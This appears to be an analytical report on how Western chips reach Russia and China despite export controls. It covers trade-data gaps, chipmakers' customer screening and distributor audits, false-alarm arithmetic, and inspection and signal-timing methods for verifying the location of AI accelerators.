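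Exporters' statistics show that direct sales of the highest-priority chips to Russia fell sharply. But according to *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia?*, Russian records show imports of those chips rising to almost $300 million in December 2022, compared with $50 million to $150 million a month in early 2020 and 2021. Most came from Hong Kong and mainland China.

Estimates from exporters' statistics are much lower. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, calculated that Hong Kong's monthly shipments of top-priority chips barely replaced what Dutch suppliers alone used to send. They acknowledge that this approach undercounts the trade and that mainland China and Hong Kong are important reasons for the gap. Countries under pressure from Washington have a motive to hide sales to Russia, and some publish trade data late or not at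 all. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023, reports no product-level data. Kazakhstan's latest figures were from February 2024.

The Russian records are therefore a better guide to how many chips arrived, at least through 2023. Later records are too incomplete for a full count, so claims about trade since then depend mostly on the weaker statistics. An apparent fall may partly reflect missing reports.

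### Hong Kong

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates security threats, used Russian customs data to examine chips arriving through Hong Kong. Bloomberg's *Chips From Texas Instruments and Other US Makers Flow Into Russia* (2023) reported that nearly 61,000 shipments of US and European chips, worth $528 million, reached more than 500 Russian companies this way in the first half of 2023. The total for all of 2022 was $400 million, so the average monthly value in early 2023 was more than two and a half times that of 2022. C4ADS itself reported that foreign subsidiaries of major American and European companies had made most of the chips.

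The four American chipmakers' exports to Hong Kong were falling while chips flowed from Hong Kong to Russia at this faster rate. In mainland China, a billion dollars of diverted chips a year would be about 0.3 percent of the $349 billion in semiconductors the country imported in 2023, too little to stand out in the totals.

Russian records also include company names. Two Hong Kong companies, Win Key and Tordan Industry, sent $62 million of chips to Russia in the period C4ADS studied. Tordan's corporate filings listed a Russian address and Russian phone numbers, and it shared a postal address with five other trading companies that the United States later sanctioned. Its website advertised the combination of a Hong Kong company and a Russian bank account. A supplier that knew only Tordan's name could have found most of this in public sources.

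But the customs records don't show how either company obtained the chips. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices told Bloomberg they had not sold directly to either one. Bloomberg also wrote that 17,000 Texas Instruments chips, worth $25 million, reached Russian businesses from January through May 2023. That would be nearly $1,500 a chip, far too much for a typical analog part, so the 17,000 are more likely shipments than individual chips.

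Other datasets confirm the importance of Hong Kong:

- An analysis of Russian customs data by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, which Asia Business Daily's *Russia bypasses China to import $1 trillion worth of US semiconductors* summarized, found that 75 percent of Russia's imports of US chips came through Hong Kong and mainland China. Turkey and the Maldives each supplied 6 percent and the Emirates 4 percent, which leaves about 9 percent for everywhere else, including Kazakhstan and Armenia.
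- The Ukrainian group StateWatch traced more than $200 million of high-priority goods from a selection of European companies through Hong Kong between March 2022 and February 2024. STMicroelectronics' products accounted for $80.2 million of this, in over 7,600 shipments.
- A later C4ADS dataset, which Silicon UK's *US Cracks Down On Tech Shipments To Russia* reported, covered August through December 2023. More than 200 Hong Kong companies sent Russian buyers nearly $2 billion of goods, of which $750 million were restricted items.

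The flow may have slowed since then. A Commerce Department official said that shipments of high-priority goods fell 28 percent through Hong Kong and 19 percent through mainland China between January and May 2024 (The Japan Times, 2024). Even after such a fall, Hong Kong would have remained one of the largest routes.

### Surges since 2024

More recent surges have often been brief. In 2023, India sold Russia at most about $10 million a month of certain high-priority electronics, a group that includes navigation equipment and digital cameras. Risinger and colleagues found that these sales reached $69 million in June 2024 and $137 million in August, when only China sold Russia more. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about financing such trade. By September, monthly sales had fallen to $7 million.

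The drop is striking, though trade kept rising for a month after the reported warning, and other causes may have contributed. Russia's imports of bearings, optical parts and similar goods from Malaysia also peaked in August 2024, at $20 million, then fell to under $1 million a month for most of 2025. Annual statistics, like those the Senate used, could easily miss a route that lasts only a few months, or show it long after traders have abandoned it.

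Central Asia shows that a surge can also persist. Eurasianet's *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions-busting* (2026) cites a Washington group's report that flows of some high-priority goods to Russia from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan increased in 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), Kyrgyzstan's imports of high-priority goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800 percent higher than before the war, and its exports of such goods to Russia were 1,200 percent higher.

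The Kyrgyz case is stronger than Kazakhstan's in the Senate data because Kyrgyzstan's imports of restricted goods from Europe and its exports of restricted goods to Russia both rose sharply. It is hard to judge quantities from percentage increases on a small base, and the two figures could cover different products. But local growth doesn't adequately explain a rise in both.

### AI hardware in Southeast Asia

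Recent surges in Southeast Asia involve far more money. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) cited Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.88 billion for all of 2024. This category includes Nvidia's AI accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* compared April's figure with 2023, when Malaysia bought so little that the increase looks much larger.

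Malaysia and its neighbors have a plausible reason to import these chips, because companies are building large data centers there. Chinese technology firms rent much of the computing power, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. A chip that stays in a Malaysian data center and serves a Chinese customer over the internet has not gone to China, though US officials may object to this. So a rise in Malaysian imports could mean ordinary growth, rented computing for Chinese firms or smuggling, and each calls for a different response.

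Nvidia's Singapore revenue is also a poor measure of how many chips arrive in Singapore. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia* puts revenue through the company's Singapore subsidiary at $104 billion in 2025, up 72 percent. But Nvidia has said that it ships most of the goods in Singapore-related sales elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*.

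Comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records is more informative. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reported for the research group Epoch AI that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap fits smuggling well, because a smuggler must deceive Malaysian customs to get the servers out but has less reason to deceive Chinese customs. Some of the gap could be innocent, since importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. China could therefore record a Malaysian-made server sold through Singapore as an import from Malaysia, even though Malaysia recorded it as an export to Singapore.

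Customs seizures have strengthened the evidence of smuggling. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 AI servers whose papers described them as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). It was the fifth such seizure of the year, and VietnamPlus' *Malaysia foils major AI chip smuggling attempt* put the combined value of the five at more than $24 million. That is under 1 percent of the gap Juniewicz found, though the two figures cover different years. Because of false descriptions like these, Malaysia's export figures might not include smuggled servers.

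Serial numbers can link a diverted product to a specific customer, which trade totals can't do. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips that turned up in a Shanghai data center. One rack would not have stood out among billions of dollars of imports, but its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, used the serial numbers to trace it to a Malaysian customer, which it could then question. The customer had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had obtained the export permits and signed agreements that barred resale to restricted destinations.

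### What a surge should trigger

A chipmaker should at least investigate when its shipments to a transit country rise sharply. It can find out which customers account for the increase, when they were founded and what they make. This would have been manageable in Kazakhstan's case, since the four companies' combined shipments for 2022 would have filled fewer than 800 reels at 2,500 chips to a reel. After BIS asked AMD to check its distribution chain, AMD searched commercial data, found 11 more companies that might have been diverting its products, and reported them to BIS.

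Chipmakers also know their monthly shipments long before governments publish trade statistics, which matters because new routes can appear within two to four months. A duty to review those shipments each quarter would cost them much less than a duty to follow every chip to its final user. BIS would still have to combine the makers' figures to catch a trader who splits orders among several of them.

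A rule would need to account for both the growth rate and the number of chips. Suppose it required an inquiry whenever annual shipments at least doubled and rose by more than 100,000 units. On the 2022 figures, that rule would have flagged Kazakhstan, Armenia and Turkey but not Georgia. It would have missed Finland, which had the largest increase in units. Any threshold will miss some important cases, and a trader who knows it can stay just below it, so BIS should be able to ask for an inquiry in other cases.

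A license requirement needs stronger evidence, because it delays every lawful buyer it covers. It could be justified by a matching rise in shipments of the same goods from the transit country to Russia, or by a gap between exporters' and importers' records too large for ordinary reporting differences to explain. The requirement could then apply to particular product codes and expire unless BIS renewed it. Exporters would have to identify the final user before shipping, and legitimate factories could still get their parts.

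The EU's decision on Kyrgyzstan is a useful example of when to go further. In April 2026, the EU banned exports of certain metalworking machines and network equipment to the country, but only after its envoy and technical officials had repeatedly asked the Kyrgyz authorities to stop re-exports to Russia. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, this was the first use of a power the EU had created in June 2023, and the ban is based on the risk posed by the country rather than by individual buyers.

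That order of steps was reasonable but slow, because the new routes through the region had appeared in 2022. A halt also punishes honest Kyrgyz workshops, and traders could move to Kazakhstan, which belongs to the same customs union. A halt is easier to justify when trade has risen on both legs of the route, the goods are important to weapons production and the transit country has refused to act. A rise in shipments into the country would not be enough on its own. Halts can have wide effects. The reported pause in Nvidia server deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026, which followed a new US license rule, affected data centers whose owners nobody had accused of smuggling.

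A rule based on surges would probably never take effect for Hong Kong and mainland China. Investigators tracing chips through these places need the names of companies that ship to Russia, which chipmakers and distributors can compare with their customer lists. Russian customs records provided many of those names through 2023. As the records have become less complete, parts recovered from weapons and makers' answers to trace requests have become more important for finding new names.

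## How much a chipmaker can see and stop

Investigators can give a chipmaker the names of companies that ship to Russia, but a name is useful only if the chipmaker can find it in its own records. The contents of those records depend on the checks the chipmaker runs, which range from checks when a buyer opens an account to audits of distributors. Texas Instruments and Analog Devices described their checks to the Senate in September 2024. Since then, Senate staff, Taiwanese prosecutors and Finnish journalists have described sales that such checks missed or could not reach.

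### Checking accounts and orders

Customers must open an account to buy directly from Texas Instruments, which compares their names with American and other lists of sanctioned and restricted parties. With each order, the company checks the customer again and reviews whether the chips need an export license. It repeats both checks just before shipment. Thompson told senators that the company screens more than four million orders a year this way.

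Repeated checks matter because BIS can add a customer to the Entity List after the customer has opened an account or even placed an order, and a single check at the start would miss this.

Texas Instruments sets its software to flag names that only resemble a listed one, which is sensible because a Chinese or Russian company name can have several English spellings. Employees and an outside firm then review each possible match. They may ask for a business registration or a government identity document, and they search commercial databases for links between the customer and other companies. They carry out tens of thousands of these reviews every quarter, and the company cancels thousands of orders a year.

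Checking customers' names against government lists works well against a listed company that orders under its own name or a similar one, but badly against a company that no government has listed yet. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found Texas Instruments weaker on this point than the other three companies it examined. AMD, Analog Devices and Intel routinely ran new customers through commercial risk software, which draws on data about a company's owners, trading partners and distribution chain. Texas Instruments used the software only after a name had produced a possible match, and not always then. If a trader's name matched no listed company but its sister company shipped to Russia, the other three makers had a chance of noticing the connection, while Texas Instruments would probably not have looked.

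Analog Devices goes further by forbidding its distributors to sell to resellers, brokers and freight forwarders. Its staff also follow up on warning signs drawn from government guidance. According to Stout, some of the roughly 5,000 buyers the company refused later appeared on the Entity List, so it had identified at least a few suspicious buyers before the government acted publicly. She did not give the number, which would be the best available measure of the policy's accuracy, since she acknowledged that many resellers and brokers are probably honest.

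The company's Grey Market Mitigation Team blocked $66 million of sales in fiscal 2023. That figure counts refused orders, and the amount kept from Russia must be smaller, because some of the buyers may have been honest and others may have bought similar parts from a competitor. Still, it shows that one chipmaker's own staff could find tens of millions of dollars of doubtful orders in a year.

Order checks are most useful when the buyer is the company that will use the chips. About 75 percent of Texas Instruments' revenue in 2023 came from direct sales, so the company can at least examine its actual customer for most of its business. Much of the rest goes through distributors that order stock for their own warehouses. A well-known American distributor will pass every check, but the check doesn't show who buys from the distributor.

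### The weakness in the Texas Instruments web store

Chipmakers sometimes have little documentation even for direct sales. BIS once gave Texas Instruments information about purchases on the company's website by a person who appeared to be involved in supplying Russia, and asked what the company knew about the end user. Texas Instruments could produce only the box the buyer had ticked to deny any military connection.

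The case weakens the companies' claim that direct customers are not the main source of diversion, because this buyer was a direct customer. One case can't disprove the claim, but a maker that does not ask direct buyers to name an end user has little evidence for it.

A tick-box gives investigators almost nothing to check. If a buyer has to name the company that will use the chips, the maker can look that company up, BIS can visit it, and a prosecutor can later prove the statement false if it was. A dishonest buyer can still lie, but has to give a specific answer that may be found to be false.

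Texas Instruments responded two days before the September 2024 hearing. It told the staff that its website also explained the EAR's rules on end users and end uses, and that customers had to accept them. Its screening against the Trade Integrity Project's data was a recent improvement, since the data had become available only that year. The staff could not establish whether the company screened every customer this way or at what stage it did so.

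At the hearing, Thompson testified that all customers had to give information about their company and the intended use of the chips, and to answer questions about military purposes. These requirements go further than the staff had described, but a buyer could still state a use, such as "industrial control," without naming the end user. In a December letter to the commerce secretary, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) again called the controls on online sales lax. The letter relied on the September findings, so it doesn't show whether the store had changed since then.

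The store could close most of this gap without questioning small buyers, such as a student ordering five amplifiers. Once a customer's purchases over a few months passed a set quantity, it could require the customer to name the end user and have an employee check the answer before shipping more.

### False end-user statements in Taiwan

An end-user statement is a buyer's signed declaration of who will use the chips, where and for what. It can block a prohibited sale when the buyer tells the truth. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *10人涉冒名台湾中科院买管制晶片转卖大陆买家被起诉*, which summarized Taiwanese press reports, makers and distributors of certain controlled chips refuse the sale if the declared customer is in mainland China. Buyers there must do without the chips or find someone to make a false declaration.

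In late September 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged ten people who had allegedly used forged documents for years to obtain controlled chips made by Texas Instruments and Analog Devices. The buyers allegedly resold the chips to Hong Kong companies, including some under mainland Chinese control. *Taiwan indicts 10 for alleged resale of US chips to China*, a Straits Times article from the news agency AFP, which obtained the indictment, put the profits at more than NT$300 million, or roughly US$10 million. It quoted prosecutors as saying that the chips could be used in radar receivers and jammers. No court has yet tried the case.

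The most detailed account is the original report by Taiwan's United Daily News, *冒中科院名義買ADI、德儀高速軍工晶片賣對岸 10業者起訴遭求重刑*. The makers would ship these chips only if the buyer supplied an end-user statement or a "know your customer's customer" document, which states the real user, use and destination. The defendants allegedly ordered in the name of the National Chung-Shan Institute of Science and Technology, Taiwan's military research institute, or claimed that their own companies would use the chips in Taiwan. They also promised not to export the chips to anyone under American sanctions.

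A check against sanctions lists would not have flagged the orders in the institute's name. The institute is a real organization, no American list bars it, and it has an obvious need for radar parts. Prosecutors say the distributors were deceived too, although former employees of three large distributors and companies that did business with them had set up the buying firms.

Some advocates want chipmakers to look into their customers' customers. In Taiwan, the makers already demanded documents about those buyers, and the defendants allegedly forged them, which is strong evidence against relying on paperwork alone. One group's sales continued until April 2026, well after Analog Devices had set up its grey-market team. The published accounts of the charges don't divide the sales by maker, so the failure can't be assigned to either company.

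But some of the lies might have been easy to expose. An employee could have found the institute's contact details independently and asked whether it had placed the order. The claims that the defendants' own companies would use the chips were harder to test, because someone would have had to visit the companies and ask what they made. A duty to verify a sample of statements, starting with the largest orders for the most sensitive chips, would therefore be more useful than a duty to collect a longer form from everyone.

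False statements also help prosecutors after the fact. The defendants face charges of fraud, forgery and money laundering. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan indicts 10 for smuggling US military-grade chips to China* suggests that this is because breaking American export rules is not a crime in Taiwan. The false declarations gave prosecutors something to charge under local law, which a tick-box alone might not have done.

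Another Taiwanese case shows how much depends on checks outside the sale. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. *Taiwan indicts nine over alleged illegal export of AI servers to China*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said that false end-user documents listed the servers as being in a rented facility in Taiwan. Buyers in China received 74 of them. Customs officers stopped the other 56 before they could leave for Japan, after noticing irregularities.

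The accused in that case include an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan unit and two employees of the Taiwan unit of Super Micro, a server maker. Prosecutors said the defendants knew that both companies had "rigorous internal control procedures" and conspired to get around them. Such controls are much weaker if the people who run them, or their coworkers, want the sale to go through.

### What distributors' reports add

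Point-of-sale data lets a chipmaker see one sale further, to the distributor's customer. The grey-market team at Analog Devices checks this data for accuracy and warning signs, and Stout said the team works with the company's data scientists. The team also follows the Ukrainian government's database of components recovered from weapons.

Checking a distributor's sales reports against its inventory can reveal unreported sales. Suppose a distributor starts the quarter with no stock of an amplifier, receives 50,000 and reports sales of 30,000. It should have 20,000 left. If an inventory audit finds only 8,000, the distributor has to explain where the other 12,000 went. Texas Instruments already audits its distributors' inventories every year, so it has much of what it needs for this comparison, provided it also receives complete sales reports.

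The reports can also reveal sudden changes in a customer's buying, such as those that Texas Instruments allegedly missed at three firms in its distribution chain. Blumenthal noted in his December 2024 letter that American and European guidance treats surging orders and addresses common among front companies as reasons for closer checks. If the allegations are right, the company could have spotted the warning signs in what its distributors' customers were ordering and where they claimed to be, without knowing anything about a distant broker.

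Point-of-sale data is only as accurate as what the customer told the distributor. In the alleged Taiwanese scheme, a report could have repeated the false name and made the sale look normal. The data also doesn't track chips after that sale. If a factory bought 10,000 chips, used 6,000 and sold the rest to a broker, the data would show a single ordinary sale.

### The 2024 comparison with customs data

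The closest thing to a test of what chipmakers can see came in early 2024, when officials from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments met the chief executives of Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Intel and AMD and asked them to do more against the diversion of chips to Russia. BIS gave each company customs data and asked it to check the data for its direct customers, its distributors' customers and any later buyers it knew about. All four found companies that posed a risk of diversion to Russia and, at BIS's request, took steps to end sales to them.

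The result is informative because the makers already held the records they searched but had lacked the names to search for. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the makers could have obtained similar names much earlier. The KSE Institute had used comparable data for a report in June 2023, at least half a year before BIS's request, and commercial risk services had built such data into their products.

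AMD later searched using its own risk software and had found 11 more suspicious companies by June 2024. This is good evidence that AMD could discover more than the first comparison had found. It also suggests that a company can do such a search without waiting for the government to supply the data.

These searches prove that routine screening had missed suspicious customers, but they are weaker evidence of how much diversion better searching would stop, and they can't be used to calculate a percentage. The staff did not publish the number of matches at the four companies, apart from AMD's extra 11, or the value of the sales involved. A match meant that a company presented a risk, and nobody reported how many of the matched companies had sent chips to Russia. Nor was there a comparison with chipmakers that had not received the data.

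AMD, Analog Devices and Intel already used risk software to screen new customers, yet all three had suspicious companies in their distribution chains. A customer that looked harmless in 2021 might have started shipping to Russia in 2022. The staff therefore urged chipmakers to run the same software on existing customers and on their distributors' customers. Once a company has the records in a usable form, it can repeat the search each month at little extra cost.

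Stout complained that the data the government sends is sometimes incomplete, anonymized, or in Russian or Chinese. A maker can't match an anonymous company at all, and may fail to recognize a Hong Kong company whose name a Russian customs clerk has spelled out in Cyrillic. BIS could solve many of these problems by including a company's registration number and street address whenever it has them.

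### Sellers that appear only once

Matching relies on past data, so it works best against companies that ship repeatedly. Many suppliers of Nvidia products to Russia did not, according to a 2026 investigation by Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, which used customs data to trace the products entering Russia after the February 2022 invasion. Tom's Hardware's *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia* reports that at least 300 companies had shipped the goods, worth at least $108 million. LB.ua's *Росія закупила продукції Nvidia на понад 100 млн євро в обхід санкцій* (2026) reports that most of them made only one such delivery. More of the companies were in China than in any other country, and most of the goods were already under EU or American sanctions when they left.

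A name in such a record usually comes to light too late to stop the sale recorded there. Governments were not much quicker to act. According to UNN's *Russian companies purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia components*, the United States or the EU later sanctioned nearly 80 of the suppliers, about a quarter. A chipmaker that relied only on official lists could have kept selling to most of the suppliers that Yle found.

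The count may exaggerate how short-lived these suppliers are. A company that sent Russia one shipment of Nvidia products may have sent ten of Intel's or Texas Instruments', which would give each maker a reason to care about the others' records. The owners may also have used another company for the next delivery. Yle's figures cover only one brand, so they don't show whether either happened.

The Finnish part of the investigation suggests that a shared buyer can link separate deliveries. Luminor, a company in Vantaa, sent Nvidia chips at least once to Mayak, a St. Petersburg business under EU sanctions. Prosecutors have charged Luminor's head with breaking sanctions, which he denies. Finnlife, another Finnish company that had previously worked closely with Luminor, was the registered agent for a shipment of Nvidia computer equipment from Turkey to Mayak. Its owner also denies any violation.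 Customs officers and investigators can follow a buyer in this way, but Nvidia ordinarily can't, because it has no dealings with Mayak and may have no record of the companies that do.

Yle did not accuse Nvidia of breaking sanctions. It asked how the company checks who finally receives its products, and Nvidia did not respond to the interview request. The customs records don't show how many resales lay between Nvidia and each exporter, so they are poor evidence of what Nvidia could have caught. They are better evidence that even a complete list of past offenders will not be enough. Chipmakers also need to check details a new company can't easily hide, such as when it was founded and whether it has any business that uses the chips.

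### What a distributor audit can find

An audit lets the chipmaker compare a distributor's reports with the files behind them. The Senate staff recommended that every audit examine point-of-sale data, check the distributor's customers against sanctions and do-not-sell lists, and review the documents the distributor collected about those customers. An auditor can then see whether the distributor asked the right questions and whether it shipped before getting answers.

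AMD planned a more demanding special audit for 2024 to check whether its distributors were sending products to the customers they had reported. An auditor could do that by comparing reported sales with delivery addresses and payments. This is better than confirming that a distributor has a written policy, because a distributor can have a good policy and still ship to the wrong company.

Makers have considerable power to insist on such tests. Texas Instruments' contracts allow it to drop a distributor immediately if it breaks the export rules. Six of the company's eight authorized distributors are based in the United States and two in Japan, which has its own controls on Russia. A distributor in either country has a lot to lose by refusing to open its files.

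An auditor who finds a complete and convincing file may not discover that the end user never ordered anything. An annual audit can miss a customer that appears and disappears between visits. Export controls can also be a small part of what an audit covers. At Analog Devices, the distributor audits cover revenue, pricing, contract compliance and inventory, and export controls are one part of contract compliance.

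In the alleged scheme in Taiwan, some of the people involved had worked for the distributors they later deceived. An auditor could therefore compare the owners of fast-growing new customers with the distributor's former employees, and ask for more evidence where the names match. A match should not mean automatic refusal, since people often leave distributors to start legitimate electronics businesses.

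### Why most alarms are false

Any of these checks will stop some honest buyers, and because diverted orders are rare, honest buyers can easily outnumber the others. An example with assumed rates shows the scale. Suppose a maker screens 4 million orders a year, about as many as Texas Instruments, and 1 in 2,000 is bound for a barred buyer. That makes 2,000 diverted orders and 3,998,000 lawful ones. Suppose also that the screen flags 90 percent of the diverted orders and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful ones:

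*Real hits = 2,000 × 0.90 = 1,800*

*False alarms = 3,998,000 × 0.01 = 39,980*

*Share of alerts that are real = 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 39,980) = 1,800 ÷ 41,780 = about 4 percent*

Reviewers would clear about 22 lawful orders for each diverted one they found. The screen would wrongly flag only 1 percent of lawful orders, but lawful orders outnumber diverted ones almost 2,000 to one.

Texas Instruments' own figures are consistent with a result of this kind. The company reports "tens of thousands" of manual reviews a quarter, or at least 80,000 and fewer than 400,000 a year, and "thousands" of cancelled orders a year, or between 2,000 and 10,000. If all the cancellations came from those reviews, between 0.5 and 12.5 percent of reviews ended in one. This is only a rough check, because a cancelled order isn't necessarily a diverted one and the company has given no estimate of how many diverted orders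 it missed.

The workload in the example is manageable. If each of the 41,780 alerts took half an hour, about 12 people could review them in a year, and Texas Instruments already carries out more reviews than that. The more serious problem is that reviewers who find almost nothing may begin to clear alerts without much thought.

Better data can help by increasing the number of real hits, reducing the number of false alarms, or both. The effects are very different:

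| Assumption | Diverted orders flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,800 | 39,980 | 4.3% |
| Screen catches 99% of diverted orders | 1,980 | 39,980 | 4.7% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.1% | 1,800 | 3,998 | 31% |
| Additional check clears 95% of false alarms but also 10% of real hits | 1,620 | 1,999 | 45% |
| Only 1 order in 20,000 is diverted | 180 | 39,998 | 0.4% |

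Cutting false alarms greatly raises the share of alerts that are real, while catching more diverted orders barely changes it. A registration number reduces false alarms because it lets the software distinguish a sanctioned company from an honest one with a similar name. An additional check helps if it uses different information from the original screen, such as whether a flagged customer was founded recently, has a working factory or appears in customs data as a supplier to Russia. Checking the same name against another copy of the same list would add almost nothing.

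Yle's findings are a reason to be careful with that additional check. If reviewers cleared every customer with no record of shipping to Russia, they would also clear most first-time suppliers. If this lost half of the real hits instead of 10 percent, the maker would stop 900 diverted orders, and about 31 percent of the remaining alerts would be real. That success rate would be far higher than in the original example, but 1,100 diverted orders would get through instead of 200. A regulator that judged makers only by the accuracy of their alerts would encourage this mistake.

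The 90 percent catch rate is also generous because it depends on diverted orders looking different from lawful ones when they reach the maker. A distributor's order for stock looks the same whether or not the chips are later diverted. If half of the 2,000 diverted orders were hidden in such stock orders, the screen would flag at most 900, and better software would not find the hidden ones. The maker would also have to screen its distributors' sales, which it can do only with their point-of-sale data.

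## Whether AI chips justify stricter duties than analog chips

A chipmaker that misses a diverted order of amplifiers has almost no chance of finding them later. AI accelerators are easier to find because each one costs as much as a car, needs a powerful server, and has an identity that can be verified over the internet. Washington's newest duties therefore apply to accelerators, which smugglers mostly send to China, and leave the rules for analog chips largely unchanged.

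### Price, numbers and power

C4ADS, the nonprofit that studied Russian customs data, also found 56 Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million in total, in sales to Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is about $30,000 a chip, while many analog chips cost less than a dollar.

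If the law required chipmakers to spend $50 per chip to register its owner and later confirm its location, the duty would add less than 0.2 percent to the price of a $30,000 accelerator. For a 50-cent amplifier, it would cost 100 times the price. Applied to all 1.15 trillion chips the industry shipped in 2021, it would cost $57.5 trillion, more than half of world economic output that year.

A duty to check the buyer of each order would cost far less than a duty to track each amplifier. A reel of 2,500 such amplifiers sells for $1,250, so a $50 check on the buyer adds 4 percent. On an order of 100 reels, it adds 0.04 percent. Although an amplifier's low price is a good argument against tracking each one, it is a poor argument against checking bulk buyers.

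| | AI accelerator | Analog chip |
|---|---|---|
| Typical price | About $30,000 | A few cents to a few dollars |
| Number | Tens of millions of Nvidia processors in service | Tens of billions a year from Texas Instruments alone |
| First buyers | Server builders, large distributors, cloud companies | More than 100,000 customers at Texas Instruments |
| Where it works | A server with heavy power and cooling | Almost any circuit board |
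| Identity | A secret key in each chip | A model number and production markings |
| Reporting its location | Possible once it is running and online | Not possible |

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia sells some accelerators directly to their users and others through server builders such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo, or through a few large distributors that supply a scattered network of resellers. Nvidia can lose track of an accelerator after a sale or two, just as Texas Instruments can with an analog chip, but an inspector has some hope of finding the accelerator afterwards.

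Inspectors can use a building's power supply to help check whether it houses the AI chips its owner bought. An Nvidia H100 accelerator draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need up to 7 megawatts before cooling, about as much as several thousand American homes. If the building could not power the chips, the inspector has found a probable violation without reading serial numbers.

Small shipments are harder to spot. The 56 chips that C4ADS found would fill seven ordinary eight-chip servers, which fit in a closet with good wiring. Some buyers also run AI programs on video game graphics cards, which shops sell singly. Anyone writing a rule for AI chips has to decide how to treat those cards, for which tracking would cost a much larger share of the price.

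### Inspections and the alleged dummy servers

Location verification means any method of confirming where a chip is after its sale. In an inspection, a data center operator first gives the inspectors its export papers, a list of serial numbers and a plan of its server racks. The inspectors then visit, find a random sample of the chips, compare their serial numbers with the list, photograph them and report any mismatches.

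Inspecting a small random sample of chips can reveal a large diversion. If an operator has secretly passed on 200 of its 2,000 chips, inspectors who ask to see 30 at random have a 96 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If the operator has passed on only 20, the chance falls to 26 percent.

Those odds hold only if inspectors can recognize a real server. In 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged method, after the real servers had left for China, members of the group set out non-working replicas bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data center's local law firm during the inspection.

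The indictment names the three men but not the company. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that a broker has pleaded guilty in a New York case over $2.5 billion of diverted Nvidia servers. This sounds like the same case, but the article doesn't mention Super Micro. In August, Super Micro confirmed that it had dismissed several employees after an investigation into smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

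If the allegations are true, an inspector who only reads labels is easy to fool. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the identities of the people who show them around, test whether the machines run and look for altered labels. An inspector could go further and use a running chip's secret key to verify its identity, a test that a replica can't pass.

Video inspections are cheaper, but an operator could send the auditor an AI-generated picture of a full server room, so the auditor should give unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random returns, in which BIS would name a few serial numbers and the operator would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An operator in Malaysia that had diverted a chip to Shanghai would struggle to get it back in that time. The returns would add little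 work for data centers, which already replace about nine of every 2,000 such chips each year because of faults, but embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

The cheapest method is operator attestation, in which the operator declares in writing that its chips are still where they should be, perhaps with inventory records attached. BIS used a version of this in a program for approved foreign data centers, which had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but it abolished the program in November. An attestation is about as reliable as an end-user statement, since a dishonest operator will sign either one.

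### Timing a signal from the chip

A chip can also help verify its own location. The maker stores a secret key in each chip and records where the chip should be. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The server then checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

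*Maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2*

If a chip in southern Malaysia is 50 kilometers by cable from a server in Singapore, a signal takes half a millisecond to travel there and back, because light moves through glass fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Routers, detours and the chip's own processing add delay. The table shows how this delay loosens the limit on how far the chip could be from the server.

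| Added delay | Total round trip | The chip must be within |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 ms | 75 km |
| 3.5 ms | 4 ms | 600 km |
| 11.5 ms | 12 ms | 1,800 km |
| 15.5 ms | 16 ms | 2,400 km |

The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal from Singapore needs at least 13 milliseconds to get there and back. A chip that replies in 4 milliseconds therefore can't be in China. A 16-millisecond reply is inconclusive, because a chip that never moved can also take that long.

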